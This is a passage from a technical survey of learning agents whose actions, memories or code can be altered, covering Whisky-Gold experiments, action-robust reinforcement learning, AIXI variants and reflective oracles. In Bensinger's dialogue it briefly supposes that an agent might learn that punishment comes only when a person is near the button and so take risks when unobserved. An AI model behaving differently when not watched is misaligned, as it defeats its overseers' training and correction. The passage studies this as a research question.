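In 2017, Jan Leike and others tested several learning methods on a problem called Whisky-Gold, in which an agent walks across a grid to a goal. A bottle of whisky lies on the direct path, but the agent can walk around it. Drinking the whisky earns a small reward but makes the agent's later moves unreliable. Langlois and Everitt used a smaller version, four squares wide and two high, to make learning easier. Once the agent drinks the whisky, a random move replaces its intended one with probability 0.9. Uniformly random moves would do little harm on such a small grid, so Langlois and Everitt made 80% of the random moves go down or left, away from the goal.

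They trained each of four algorithms 15 times and looked at whether the finished policy headed for the whisky at its first opportunity.

| Algorithm | Next action used in learning | Drinks? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The best one available | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | The one the policy picks | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | The one the agent executes | No |
| Evolution strategy | None, since it scores whole policies | No |

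The Q-learning agent often moved at random after drinking the whisky. Q-learning attributed the result of each random move to the move the agent executed, and so learned correctly that moving left takes the agent left. It therefore valued the whisky as a small reward followed by a straight walk to the goal.

The experiment doesn't distinguish Empirical Sarsa from reward maximisation. After a drink, a random move is equally likely to replace any move the agent chooses, so choosing the best move is still optimal. Ignoring interference with the current action is therefore harmless here, but not at a panel that usually swaps its levers.

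Leike's team had suspected that the difference depended on whether a method is *on-policy*, like Sarsa, which learns the value of the policy it is following, or *off-policy*, like Q-learning. Virtual Sarsa counts against this explanation, because it is on-policy and its agent still drinks. The difference depends instead on which action the method uses in its update. Orseau and Armstrong had found a similar split in 2016 for interruptions that temporarily replace an agent's policy. Q-learning and a modified Sarsa ignored them, while ordinary Sarsa did not.

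Changing what the agent records can also change what it learns. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would avoid the whisky if it updated the value of the intended move, because the unreliable moves would then be part of how the world responds. At the panel that swaps its levers nine times out of ten, an agent that recorded levers instead of gates would learn that the left lever is worth $2.80 and the right one $9.20. It would earn more despite knowing less about what it had done. This works only if the interference depends on the agent's choice in its current state, and not on the rest of its policy.

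Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. In their example, a mouse on ice can aim left or right, and it slips the other way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so aiming right gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time. If it slipped three quarters of the time instead, it should aim left. A mouse trained by Q-learning on its executed moves would adapt if the cheese moved, but not if the ice changed, so it would keep aiming right and get the cheese only 30% of the time.

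Kenton and colleagues also redraw Langlois and Everitt's diagram of the modified-action problem to show that a policy can take account of how the channel works, but no single decision can depend on how the channel is about to change that decision. They add that a policy usually stops adapting when training ends, so their definition counts the training process as an agent but generally not the policy it produced.

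### Channels that respond to the policy

When P depends on the policy's probabilities, and not just on the action the policy picks, randomising can be strictly better than any fixed choice. Langlois and Everitt built a small example with three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. The channel executes each action a with probability proportional to exp(−3π(a)), so it is more likely to execute actions to which the policy gives low probability.

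| Policy | Executes 1 | Executes 0 | Executes −1 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose 1 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.49 | −0.46 |
| Always choose 0 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Always choose −1 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.46 |
| Choose 1, 0 and −1 with probabilities 0.02, 0.33 and 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.55 |

The evolution strategy found the mixture in the last row. Always choosing the worst action nearly prevents the agent from executing it, but leaves the other two equally likely. Sometimes choosing the middle action makes the agent execute that one less often too, and so the best one more often. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa settled on always choosing 1, the worst of the three fixed choices.

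The argument against coin flips fails here because the executed probabilities are not linear in the policy. But non-linearity doesn't always make randomising worthwhile. The filter that forbids one action and rescales the probabilities of the others is also non-linear, yet always choosing the best permitted action is optimal.

With a channel of this kind, Empirical Sarsa may also have no policy to converge to. In another of Langlois and Everitt's examples, the first action gives a reward of 2 and ends the task, the second gives −2 and ends it, and the third gives 1 and lets the agent choose again. The discount factor is 0.9. The channel replaces the third action with the second if the policy is certain to choose the third, and otherwise changes nothing.

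If the agent plans to take the first action, then executing the third now and the first next is worth 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8, which is more than 2, so the third action looks better. But if the agent plans always to take the third, then executing it now leads to the second action next, which is worth 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 in total, so the first looks better. Each plan makes another one more attractive, as in the Death in Damascus problem. Langlois and Everitt prove that no policy, randomised or not, satisfies the equations behind Empirical Sarsa.

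A reward maximiser faces a different difficulty, which is that no policy is best. Always choosing the first action is worth 2, and always choosing the third is worth −2 because the channel then changes the action. Choosing the third with probability 0.99 and the first otherwise is worth about 9.3, and raising that probability to 0.999 increases the value to about 9.9. The policy can always be improved slightly by moving the probability closer to 1 without reaching it.

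### Replaced actions and pushed actions

A designer who doesn't know how a robot's actions will go wrong may want a policy that does well in the worst case. Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, study two adversaries who know the agent's policy but not the outcomes of its random choices. At each step, the first adversary has probability α of replacing the agent's action with whichever is worst for the agent. The second changes every action slightly.

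With the first adversary, some deterministic policy is always optimal. For a single choice, the value of intending a is

(1 − α) r(a) + α min r(b),

where r is the reward and the minimum is over all the actions b that the adversary could execute. The second term is the same whatever the agent intends, so the agent should intend the action with the highest reward. In a longer task, r(a) becomes the value of executing a now and then facing more possible takeovers. An agent near a cliff should therefore move away from the edge, since a takeover there would be disastrous, but it never has to disguise its current move. Empirical Sarsa chooses its actions in much the same way, taking account of later interference but not of interference with the current action.

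With the second adversary, the agent executes (1 − α)a + αb, where a is its own action, b is the adversary's, and both lie between −1 and 1. Tessler and colleagues prove that the best policy may have to be randomised, using an example in which the reward is the square of the executed action, so the agent wants that action to be as far from 0 as possible. If α is 0.2 and the agent always chooses 1, the adversary chooses −1 and the executed action is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, for a reward of 0.36. If the agent instead tosses a fair coin to choose between 1 and −1, the adversary doesn't know which it will be. Choosing 1 would make the executed action either 1 or −0.6, for an average reward of 0.68. The adversary does best by choosing 0, which makes the executed action 0.8 or −0.8, for a reward of 0.64.

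| α | Takeover, fixed action or coin | Push, best fixed action | Push, fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |

As with minimax regret, the coin helps only because the adversary has to commit before the coin lands. If the adversary could see the result first, the reward would fall back to 0.36.

They also trained simulated robots against each adversary. Takeovers represented sudden shoves, and pushes represented a robot being heavier or lighter than expected. In most tasks, both kinds of training made robots perform better than ordinary ones, even when nothing disturbed them. Training against takeovers did not help with balancing a pole, perhaps because the adversary was strong enough to stop the agent from learning the task at all. The experiments did not test whether randomising helps, because Tessler and colleagues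 trained only deterministic policies, even against the adversary for which the best policy may be randomised.

Their exact method for takeovers requires the agent to know the rewards and how its actions lead from one state to another. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Action Robust Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Policy Execution Uncertainty*, showed how to learn a robust policy without this knowledge. Their algorithm trains in a simulator, where it executes the adversary's action with the takeover probability and the agent's action otherwise. It chooses the agent's actions using optimistic estimates and the adversary's using pessimistic ones. The gap between the two estimates bounds how much worse the current policy can be than the best robust policy.

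Liu and colleagues prove that, over a large number K of episodes, regret relative to the best robust policy grows no faster than √(SAH³K), apart from logarithmic factors, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in each episode. No algorithm can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors, because the same lower bound holds for ordinary learning, where the takeover probability is zero. Halving the error in the final policy takes about four times as many episodes, with or without an adversary.

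### Seeing the action or only the outcome

The algorithm of Liu and colleagues always has access to the action it executed, because it simulates the takeovers itself. An agent outside a simulator may observe only the outcome. Suppose the left gate gives a prize 80% of the time and the right gate 30% of the time, and a panel swaps its levers on each pull with probability 0.3. The left lever then wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 65% of the time, and the right lever 45%. An agent that observes only its prizes can learn these rates and will end up pulling the left lever. But the rates differ by 20 percentage points instead of 50, so the agent needs about six times as many pulls to tell the levers apart as to tell the gates apart.

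This agent can never work out which gate it has been opening. It would get the same results if the wiring were perfect and the gates gave prizes 65% and 45% of the time, or if the better gate were on the right and the panel swapped its levers 70% of the time. It doesn't need to know, as long as the panel doesn't change. But if an electrician repaired the wiring, an agent that had been watching the gates would know at once which lever to pull, while one that had seen only prizes might have to start learning again.

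Learning from outcomes is harder in longer tasks because an action's value depends on what the agent does later. The algorithm in *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (2026) handles this by working backwards. It tries all the remaining candidate actions at the last step and keeps the one that looks best, then does the same for the step before while holding the later choices fixed.

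*Generator-Mediated Bandits* (Brooks, Durham and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that can see both what took effect and how well it worked. For example, an agent in a health app chooses a prompt, and a language model responds by writing an encouraging message to a user. The user reads the message but never sees the prompt. The agent sees the message and then some measure of the user's response, such as activity. The prompt is the intended action, the message is the executed one, and the language model is the channel between them.

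Standard posterior sampling would ignore the message and learn only how well each prompt works. Brooks and colleagues' method separately learns which messages each prompt tends to produce and how people respond to different messages. At each step it draws one hypothesis about the messages and one about the responses from its posterior, uses both to calculate the average response each prompt would get, and picks the prompt with the highest average.

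The agent thus learns from the executed action but chooses among intended ones. Q-learning also learns from executed actions, but wrongly treats them as actions the agent can choose directly. In the health app, that would mean picking a prompt because it might produce an excellent message, even if it usually produces a poor one.

Seeing the messages speeds up learning because different prompts can produce similar messages, so a response to one message is evidence about many prompts. Brooks and colleagues describe each message by d numerical features, such as how optimistic or formal it is. They derive upper bounds on regret relative to the best prompt when the response is linear in these features. Suppose there are 25 prompts and four kinds of situation, and that the variation between messages from one prompt matters as much as the variation in how people respond to a given message. Leaving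 out constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds after T messages are:

| Method | 3 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the messages | 20√T | 20√T |
| Learn about messages and responses together | 13√T | 40√T |
| Study the language model beforehand | 3√T | 30√T |

The last method has the agent try out its prompts many times before any user is involved, so it knows fairly accurately what messages to expect. If a few features are enough to predict how people will respond, seeing the messages greatly improves the bound. With 30 features, the agent has so much to learn about the messages that ignoring them gives a better bound.

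Brooks and colleagues tested their two methods in simulations based on a 2023 study of the mental health of medical interns. When only a message's optimism affected the response, both had lower regret than standard posterior sampling, and the one that studied the language model beforehand did best. Adding more prompts made little difference to that method but made the other, which learned everything at once, perform worse because it had to learn what each new prompt produced in each situation.

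The advantage disappeared when the agent tracked the wrong features. If the feature it tracked was only weakly related to optimism, it could do worse than an agent that ignored the messages. An agent that looks only at prompts and responses learns slowly, but it can't go wrong by relying on a mistaken theory of why messages work.

Brooks and colleagues assume that every message reaches the user as the language model wrote it. They note that a real health app might need a safety filter to check messages first, and that their methods and proofs might have to change to allow for one.

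## Universal agents whose actions can be overwritten (2011 to today)

The filters, faults and adversaries that learning agents face usually change the agent's actions but not its memory or reasoning. In a real machine, an accident that moves its arm could also corrupt its records or its program. Theorists have studied this problem mainly by modifying AIXI, whose definition is exact enough to show where it assumes that nothing external can interfere with the agent's memory or reasoning.

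At each step AIXI takes an action a and receives a *percept* e, which consists of an observation and a reward r. Its hypotheses are programs that read its actions and print percepts. A program q that is ℓ(q) bits long has a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), so a 10-bit program starts with eight times the weight of a 13-bit one. If m is the last step AIXI plans for, its action at step k, as given in *intuitive explanation of aixi*, is

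aₖ = argmax_{aₖ} Σ_{eₖ} max_{aₖ₊₁} Σ_{eₖ₊₁} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{eₘ} (rₖ + … + rₘ) Σ_{q : q(a₁…aₘ) = e₁…eₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q)).

The last sum adds up the weights of all the programs that would print a given sequence of percepts in response to a given sequence of actions. Programs that have already got a percept wrong drop out of the sum, which is how AIXI learns. The other sums average over what might happen next, and each "max" picks AIXI's best action at that point. Like a chess player, AIXI looks ahead through its own moves and the possible replies, then makes the first move of the best plan. No computer could carry out this calculation, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls that the big crux.

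The formula places AIXI's actions outside the world in two ways. The actions are inputs to q, so no hypothesis assigns probabilities to them. The formula also takes a "max" over every future action, which assumes that AIXI will do whatever it then judges best. AIXI cannot correct this by considering hypotheses that include itself, because, as Meulemans and colleagues point out, it is harder to compute than any environment it considers.

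This is harmless if the fault lies between AIXI's command and the world, because some program q describes a lever panel with crossed wires. It becomes a problem when something changes the machine that gives the commands.

### The anvil problem

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a robot running a very good approximation of AIXI would at some point drop an anvil on its own head to see what happens. According to the wiki entry *Anvil Problem*, his reason was that AIXI cannot represent an outside event changing how it computes. It may predict that its camera will go dark, but it still plans as if it will be choosing the best action after the impact.

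*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) presents the dispute as a dialogue between a critic and a defender. The defender suggests that engineers could train the robot by lowering its reward whenever it picks up the anvil or nears a cliff, and argues that AIXI is so good at finding patterns that it would extend the lesson to new dangers. The critic answers that AIXI would learn what its trainers punish, which may differ from what would destroy it. It might also notice that punishments come only when someone's hand is near a button, which would give it a reason to try the cliff when nobody is around.

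The defender also suggests harmless tampering, such as holding a magnet to a fuse so that the robot's right arm slows down. The critic objects that this will not teach AIXI much about tampering with its memory, because it may forget the lesson along with everything else. A person who sees an anvil crush someone's skull concludes that it would crush theirs too. AIXI cannot learn from others in this way, because it has no hypothesis in which a machine it is watching runs the same calculation as it does.

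AIXI can represent its own death. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, note that its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. If they add up to 0.9, one can read the missing 0.1 as the probability that no percept will come. They prove that such an agent acts as if death were a state with a reward of zero forever. If it knows its environment and its rewards are never negative, it therefore avoids certain death. If its rewards are always negative, it seeks death, although subtracting a constant from every reward normally doesn't change an agent's choices.

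But AIXI can't learn its risk of death from experience. Suppose it starts with equal probabilities for a safe world and one that kills it with probability 0.1 at each step. If it is alive after 50 steps, it will consider the safe world about 194 times as probable as the deadly one, even if it has only been lucky. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death on the path it is following goes to zero, whatever the true risk is. In some cases it continues to expect death from actions it has never taken, so it might leave the anvil alone forever. But that caution would have to come from its prior, because AIXI couldn't have learned it from its own experience.

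A glancing blow raises a different problem. It could leave the robot running and receiving percepts, but doing things that it did not choose.

### Memories that the world can rewrite

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) let the environment read and write the code of AIXI-like agents. In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring then protected the agent's code but let the environment change its memory. In their model, the environment's output at one step becomes the agent's entire memory at the next.

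A deterministic agent has one way to detect that its memory has been altered, which is to run its own policy on the observations it remembers and check that the resulting actions match the ones it remembers. Orseau and Ring show that the environment can get around this check. For example, it could let ten steps accumulate, delete the last five, and change the final observation of those that remain. The agent is left with a shorter but plausible past, and the environment can repeat this forever.

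A reliable clock would reveal the missing steps. Even so, Orseau and Ring argue, without a full proof, that the environment could fool a reward-maximising agent any number of times. Once the agent's behaviour becomes predictable, the environment can compute what the agent would have done in a past that never happened and write that into the agent's memory. They think an agent that acts only to gain knowledge would be much harder to fool, because its actions are too hard to predict.

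Their most striking result is that some environments reward only agents that randomise. Suppose the agent has two actions, A and B, and the environment follows these rules:

1. After each of the first two steps, it sets the agent's memory to "blank" and gives no reward. It keeps its own record of the agent's second action.
2. At every later step, if the agent repeats its second action, the environment sets the memory to "blank" and gives no reward.
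3. If the agent does anything else, the environment sets the memory to "prize" and gives a reward of 1.

A deterministic agent chooses its second action with a blank memory. At the third step its memory is blank again, so it does the same thing, gets nothing, and has its memory blanked once more. It earns nothing forever, even if it knows the rules. An agent that tosses a fair coin at each step departs from its second action half the time, so its average reward is 1/2. With n actions, choosing evenly among them earns an average of 1 − 1/n. (Orseau and Ring give 1/n, which fits their rules only when n is 2.)

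An agent can do even better with a biased coin. Suppose it takes A with probability 0.9 when its memory is blank and always takes B when its memory shows the prize. Its second action is A nine times in ten. In those cases it eventually takes B, sees the prize, and keeps taking B for a reward of 1 at every step. Including the cases in which its second action is B, its long-run average reward is about 0.95. Raising the probability of A towards 1 brings the average arbitrarily close to 1, but at exactly 1 the agent always takes A when its memory is blank and earns nothing.

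The coin helps this agent, like the absent-minded driver, act differently in situations it can't tell apart. A pseudorandom number generator would not work, because the environment would reset its stored value along with the rest of the agent's memory. The agent would not need the coin if it had a clock that the environment couldn't change, because it could then take A at the second step and B from then on.

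An agent that knows its memory may be false must estimate how likely each possible world was to produce its current memory. This likelihood depends on the agent's earlier actions, which depended on what it remembered then and what it expected to do later. Orseau and Ring avoid this circularity by treating all past action sequences of the same length as equally likely. They suspect there may be no uniquely correct way to assign these probabilities.

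### An agent that is only bits on the world's tape

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, then put the whole agent inside the environment. In their first version, the agent still does its own computing. At each step it proposes a policy for its next self, but the environment determines which policy that next self will have. No agent can do well in all such environments, because for any agent there is one that never rewards that agent's code and gives every other agent a reward of 1 at each step.

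In the second version the environment does the computing as well. The world is like a computer with several tapes, and the agent is just the bits on one of them. If πₜ stands for those bits at step t, the value of what has happened so far is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ_{πₜ} ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)],

where ρ gives the probability of each new state of the bits, u is utility and γₜ is the weight on utility at step t. The best agent is the initial string π₁, up to some maximum length, that has the highest value.

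The formula contains no actions, so there is no difference between intended and executed actions. Orseau and Ring illustrate this with a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, as in Conway's Game of Life. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern called its heart, and utility is 1 for every step the heart survives. Small moving patterns can drift in from outside and destroy the heart, so a good initial square might include mechanisms for detecting and avoiding them.

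In this model, only the person who sets the initial cells makes a real choice, and Savage's argument against tossing a coin applies to that person. The best square might still contain and use a source of randomness, because its world might keep resetting its memory.

Wyeth and Hutter doubt that Orseau and Ring's model is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Orseau and Ring admit that it makes an agent's actions harder to reason about, and that we know very little about ρ, which stands for the universe we live in. The model also leaves the best string to handle any reasoning about itself. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studied one difficulty with this, which MIRI's *New paper* (2014) summarises. In a model based on formal logic, an agent that treats its future selves as an ordinary part of the world can reason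 its way into putting off an important task forever.

### Recomputing one's own choices

A proposal by Wyeth and Hutter stays much closer to AIXI. It came out of their disagreement about the anvil. Hutter had always insisted that AIXI would not drop it, since people long believed in immaterial souls and still mostly stayed alive. They eventually realised that they were making different assumptions about a case that AIXI's definition leaves open.

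The formula specifies what AIXI does after any history that it could have produced itself. But if something overwrites one of its actions, its record may contain an action that it would never have chosen. The obvious extension is to accept the record and plan the best way to continue. AIXI then acts like someone who takes over the controller after watching a foolish friend play a video game, and who does not treat the friend's choice of bad moves as evidence about the rules of the game.

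*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) uses an example from Samuel Alexander to show why this is a problem. A robot is cleaning up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. An ordinary AIXI would keep returning to those rooms, planning each time to behave properly. The Q-learning agent that drank the whisky made a similar mistake, because it too learned only from the actions it executed.

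The alternative, which Wyeth calls "hardened AIXI", ignores its record of past actions. At each step it recomputes from the beginning what AIXI would have chosen first, what it would have chosen next given the first percept, and so on. It then interprets its percepts as the world's responses to those choices. Orseau and Ring's agent also recomputes its actions, but does so to find out whether its memory is false.

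The interference is an execution channel f(ã | a) that can also depend on everything that has happened so far. If μ is the true environment, one can fold f into it to get an extended environment μ_f, which responds to intended actions:

μ_f(e₁…eₜ | a₁…aₜ) = Σ_{ã₁…ãₜ} μ(e₁…eₜ | ã₁…ãₜ) ∏ᵢ f(ãᵢ | aᵢ, earlier executed actions and percepts).

The theorem is that hardened AIXI, acting in μ with f interfering, gets each sequence of percepts with the same probability as ordinary AIXI in μ_f with nothing interfering. The two therefore have the same expected reward. The proof uses the fact that hardened AIXI's commands depend only on its percepts and are the same ones AIXI would give in μ_f. Summing over the actions that f might execute then gives the formula for μ_f.

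Suppose a robot pulls one of two levers, twice. The left lever pays $10 and the right lever $2, and the robot sees what it gets. For simplicity, it considers only two hypotheses. It assigns probability 0.7 to its arm following its commands and 0.3 to the true hypothesis, that a fault in its circuits swaps every command.

Both kinds of AIXI first choose left, but the arm pulls right and the robot gets $2. Ordinary AIXI reads "right, $2" in its record and takes this to mean that it chose right. Choosing right with swapped commands would have produced $10, so it becomes certain that its arm obeys. It chooses left again and gets another $2. Hardened AIXI works out that it must have chosen left, which could produce $2 only if something is swapping its commands, so it now chooses right. The arm pulls left and the robot gets $10, for a total of $12 instead of $4.

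In the extended environment, choosing left pays $2 and choosing right pays $10. An AIXI agent there with the same two hypotheses and no interference would also choose left, then right, and earn $12, as the theorem requires.

The example also shows why it is important to record the right action. *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) builds a universal learner on the rule that actions are interventions and not evidence. Ordinary AIXI also follows this rule but still reaches the wrong conclusion, because it applies the rule to an action it did not choose.

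Hardened AIXI could learn about anvils from the harmless tampering that Bensinger's defender proposed. After engineers interfered with its circuits in various ways, it would give more weight to hypotheses in which f follows the physics of those circuits. Those hypotheses would suggest that crushing the circuits causes permanent interference, and perhaps a permanent end to reward. It could reach this conclusion without representing its choices as the product of a machine.

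AIXI seems unlikely to go further and conclude that its choices never matter, even though its circuits move the arm whether or not anyone interferes. When nobody interferes, the hypothesis that the arm does what AIXI chooses predicts every movement exactly. Predicting the same movements from the physics of the circuits would be much harder, and no program on AIXI's list can simulate AIXI perfectly.

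### Conditions on the theorem

By the theorem, hardened AIXI does as well as AIXI would in μ_f, but AIXI might not do well there. A version of the theorem holds for any deterministic policy, including a foolish one. AIXI can stop exploring too soon in an ordinary environment, and hardened AIXI can make the same mistake about interference.

To learn what f does, AIXI also needs μ_f to be among its hypotheses, so f must be computable. Random bit flips with computable probabilities meet this requirement, but a second AIXI that overwrites the first one's actions does not. If a supervisor inspects the agent's whole policy, the theorem still holds for the interference that AIXI's own policy provokes. However, AIXI plans as though f would stay the same whatever its policy, when another policy might have provoked less interference.

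The agent must also be able to recompute its past choices exactly. This multiplies the work by roughly the number of steps so far, which matters little to an agent with unlimited computing power. A real machine can only approximate AIXI, and the approximation may improve with more time or better hardware. Suppose the robot's arm obeys it perfectly, and on the first pull it chooses right based on a rough calculation. By the second pull it calculates better and works out that AIXI would have chosen left. If it assumes that it did choose left, it will take the $2 as proof that something swaps its commands, and it will choose right again.

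| What went wrong on the first pull | Trusts its record | Recomputes its choice |
|---|---|---|
| A fault that swaps every command | $4 | $12 |
| A single error in calculation | $12 | $4 |

A robot with more hypotheses could allow for isolated errors, but it would then need more evidence to tell them from a lasting fault. Such a robot might also treat its weaker past calculations as interference and seek more computing power to reduce it, though nobody has proved this.

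Recomputing also requires an accurate memory of past percepts. An environment that can rewrite that memory, as in Orseau and Ring's model, can make the agent recompute choices different from the ones it made. If the environment can change the agent's code, the agent has no fixed policy to recompute from.

Even if all of this works, the agent can learn about interference only from percepts that reveal it. AIXI's percepts include its rewards, so interference that never affects its percepts does no harm by AIXI's own standard. It may still harm the people who built the agent, for instance if the robot's mistakes drain a bank account that it never sees.

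Interference that becomes apparent only when it is too late, as with the anvil, is worse for AIXI itself. If nobody has ever tampered with the robot's circuits, hardened AIXI must rely almost entirely on its prior. Seeing anvils crush other computers might not help, because hardened AIXI may be unable to infer from the existence of computers that it is running on one.

The robot can still compare its options by their expected reward, as the lever-puller with silent gates can. Suppose it expects to gain 5 units of reward from seeing what the anvil does, but would lose 1,000 units if the anvil ended its rewards permanently. It should leave the anvil alone if its prior gives that outcome a probability of 1%, but drop the anvil if the probability is 0.1%.

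## Agents that have to predict their own actions (2015 to today)

Hardened AIXI treats interference as part of the outside world and still assumes that it will always choose the best command. An agent could instead predict its own actions the same way it predicts everything else. If a cleaning robot's record shows that it misbehaves in radioactive rooms, the robot could predict that it would misbehave in the next one, and so stay out.

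Meulemans and colleagues give another reason for an agent to predict its own actions. They argue that an agent can't accurately predict others who are trying to predict it unless it treats itself as part of the world they share. Levi and Spohn object only to an agent assigning probabilities to the choice it is making now, but AIXI doesn't assign probabilities to its later choices either.

### An optimiser missing from its own list

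AIXI is too hard to compute to be put on its own list of hypotheses, which would be the obvious remedy. Its predictions come from *Solomonoff induction*, which averages over all programs, giving shorter ones more weight. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, point out that this method must produce a prediction even if some of the programs run forever. It therefore needs an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program ever stops. But this oracle only answers questions about ordinary programs, not about a predictor that itself consults an oracle. A stronger oracle could answer questions about that predictor, but predicting all the programs that use the stronger oracle would require an even stronger one.

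A deterministic predictor faces a simpler obstacle. If its list includes programs that can consult it, one of them can get the prediction of its own next action and then do the opposite, so the predictor will be wrong about that program whatever it outputs.

The same thing happens when two optimisers predict each other. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. One player wins if the coins match, the other if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic and each correctly predicts the other. Whichever pair of coins they show, the loser could have won by showing the other side, so at least one of them was not optimising. Meulemans and colleagues explain that adding each player's policy to the other's list may not fix this. The longer list changes what the other player expects and therefore its best policy, which may not be on the first player's list.

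A short list of policies can avoid the problem. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a repeated *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Every policy on the list cooperates until some set round and then defects, or defects forever as soon as anyone else has. Whatever a player believes about which of these policies its opponent is using, one of them is its best reply. But a player that considers only these policies can't learn to predict an opponent who behaves in any other way.

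### An oracle that sometimes tosses a coin

A *reflective oracle* answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. Given a program, an input and a number p, the oracle must answer "yes" if the program's probability of outputting 1 on that input is above p, and "no" if it is below. If the probability equals p, the oracle may answer at random.

A program could query whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then output 1 if the answer is "no" and 0 if it is "yes".

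| Oracle's probability of "yes" | Program's probability of outputting 1 | Answer the rules require |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Either |
| 1 | 0 | No |

Only the third row is consistent, so the oracle has to toss a fair coin. A deterministic oracle could not answer this question correctly.

An agent can use the oracle to estimate any program's probabilities by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. Ten questions narrow a probability to within about 0.001. If a program might never output anything, the oracle assigns the probability of that happening to the possible outputs instead. For example, if a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever, the oracle can treat its probability of outputting 1 as any number from 0.3 to 0.5.

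The agent can also use the oracle to choose. Let V(A) and V(B) be the values of two actions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability

½(1 + V(A) − V(B))

and asks whether this is above one half. If A is worth 0.6 and B is worth 0.5, the probability is 0.55, so the answer is "yes" and the agent takes A. The agent randomises only if the two are tied. Because it is itself a program that consults the oracle, it can be on its own list.

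This is compatible with Savage's argument, which allows tossing a coin to break a tie. In matching pennies, a player who expects its opponent to toss a fair coin would do just as well by always showing heads. The coin is needed because otherwise the players' predictions of each other could not all be true.

Reflective oracles exist, and some are *limit-computable*, meaning that an ordinary program can keep revising its estimates of the oracle's probabilities until they are as close as you like, but can't compute how close they are at any point.

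### Learning to play against other learners

In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who maximise expected reward in a repeated game eventually play much as they would in a *Nash equilibrium*, where no player can gain by changing its policy alone. Their main condition was that each player's prior must assign positive probability to the policies the others are using. This condition is called a *grain of truth*. For two decades, nobody found a large class of policies that met it and also contained the players' own best policies.

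Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein's *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) solves this problem with the class of all policies that a program with access to a given reflective oracle can follow. The paper's main result applies even if players don't know the rules of the game or that there are other players. If every player uses posterior sampling, then for any small ε, the probability that a given player's policy is within ε of its best reply approaches 1.

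For each player, the game and the other players form a single environment. The reflective oracle ensures that this environment is on the player's list, so the earlier theorem about posterior sampling in a single environment applies. Players who maximise expected reward have no such guarantee, because they may stop exploring too soon.

Wyeth and colleagues made the proofs simpler and more complete, partly by letting the oracle answer questions about programs with more than two possible outputs. They also gave the first full proof that the new class meets Kalai and Lehrer's condition. The 2016 paper had only suggested that it does.

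| What the players know | How they choose | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| The rules of a repeated game | Highest expected reward | Play close to an approximate Nash equilibrium |
| Neither the rules nor the other players | Highest expected reward | No guarantee |
| Neither the rules nor the other players | Posterior sampling | Each policy very probably close to a best reply |

The result in the first row is surprising because such players can always do equally well without randomising, yet in matching pennies they end up choosing heads or tails at random if they care mainly about the current round. Earlier work by Dean Foster and Peyton Young seemed to rule this out. They added a small random amount to each payoff, which made exact ties so rare that the players had no reason to randomise. Wyeth and colleagues avoid this by allowing only payoffs that a program can compute. The oracle can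 then influence the players' beliefs enough to make heads and tails exactly equal in value. The result therefore depends on an exactness that real payoffs might not have.

It also requires all players to share an oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this hard to justify for people in general, but reasonable for one agent predicting itself.

An agent may play close to a best reply and still get a poor result. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that two agents using posterior sampling in a repeated prisoner's dilemma may end up always defecting, since this is also a Nash equilibrium.

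### Planning one step ahead

Elliot Catt and colleagues proposed *Self-AIXI* in 2023. It has two sets of beliefs, one about its environment and one about its own policy. For each action it could take now, it asks how much reward it will get if it then behaves as it expects to. With ζ for its prediction of its own actions, ξ for its prediction of percepts and γ for the discount factor, the value of action a after history h is

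Q(h, a) = Σₑ ξ(e | h, a) [r + γ V(h a e)],

where V is the expected reward from then on if ζ generates the actions. AIXI has a "max" over each later action where Self-AIXI has a prediction.

Although Self-AIXI optimises only its next action, it can come to plan further ahead. It learns from its history that it chooses better actions than it first predicted, so it expects to make better choices later on. It then uses that expectation when choosing its next action. Meulemans and colleagues compare this to MuZero, a game-playing program that learns to predict the outcome of its own searches.

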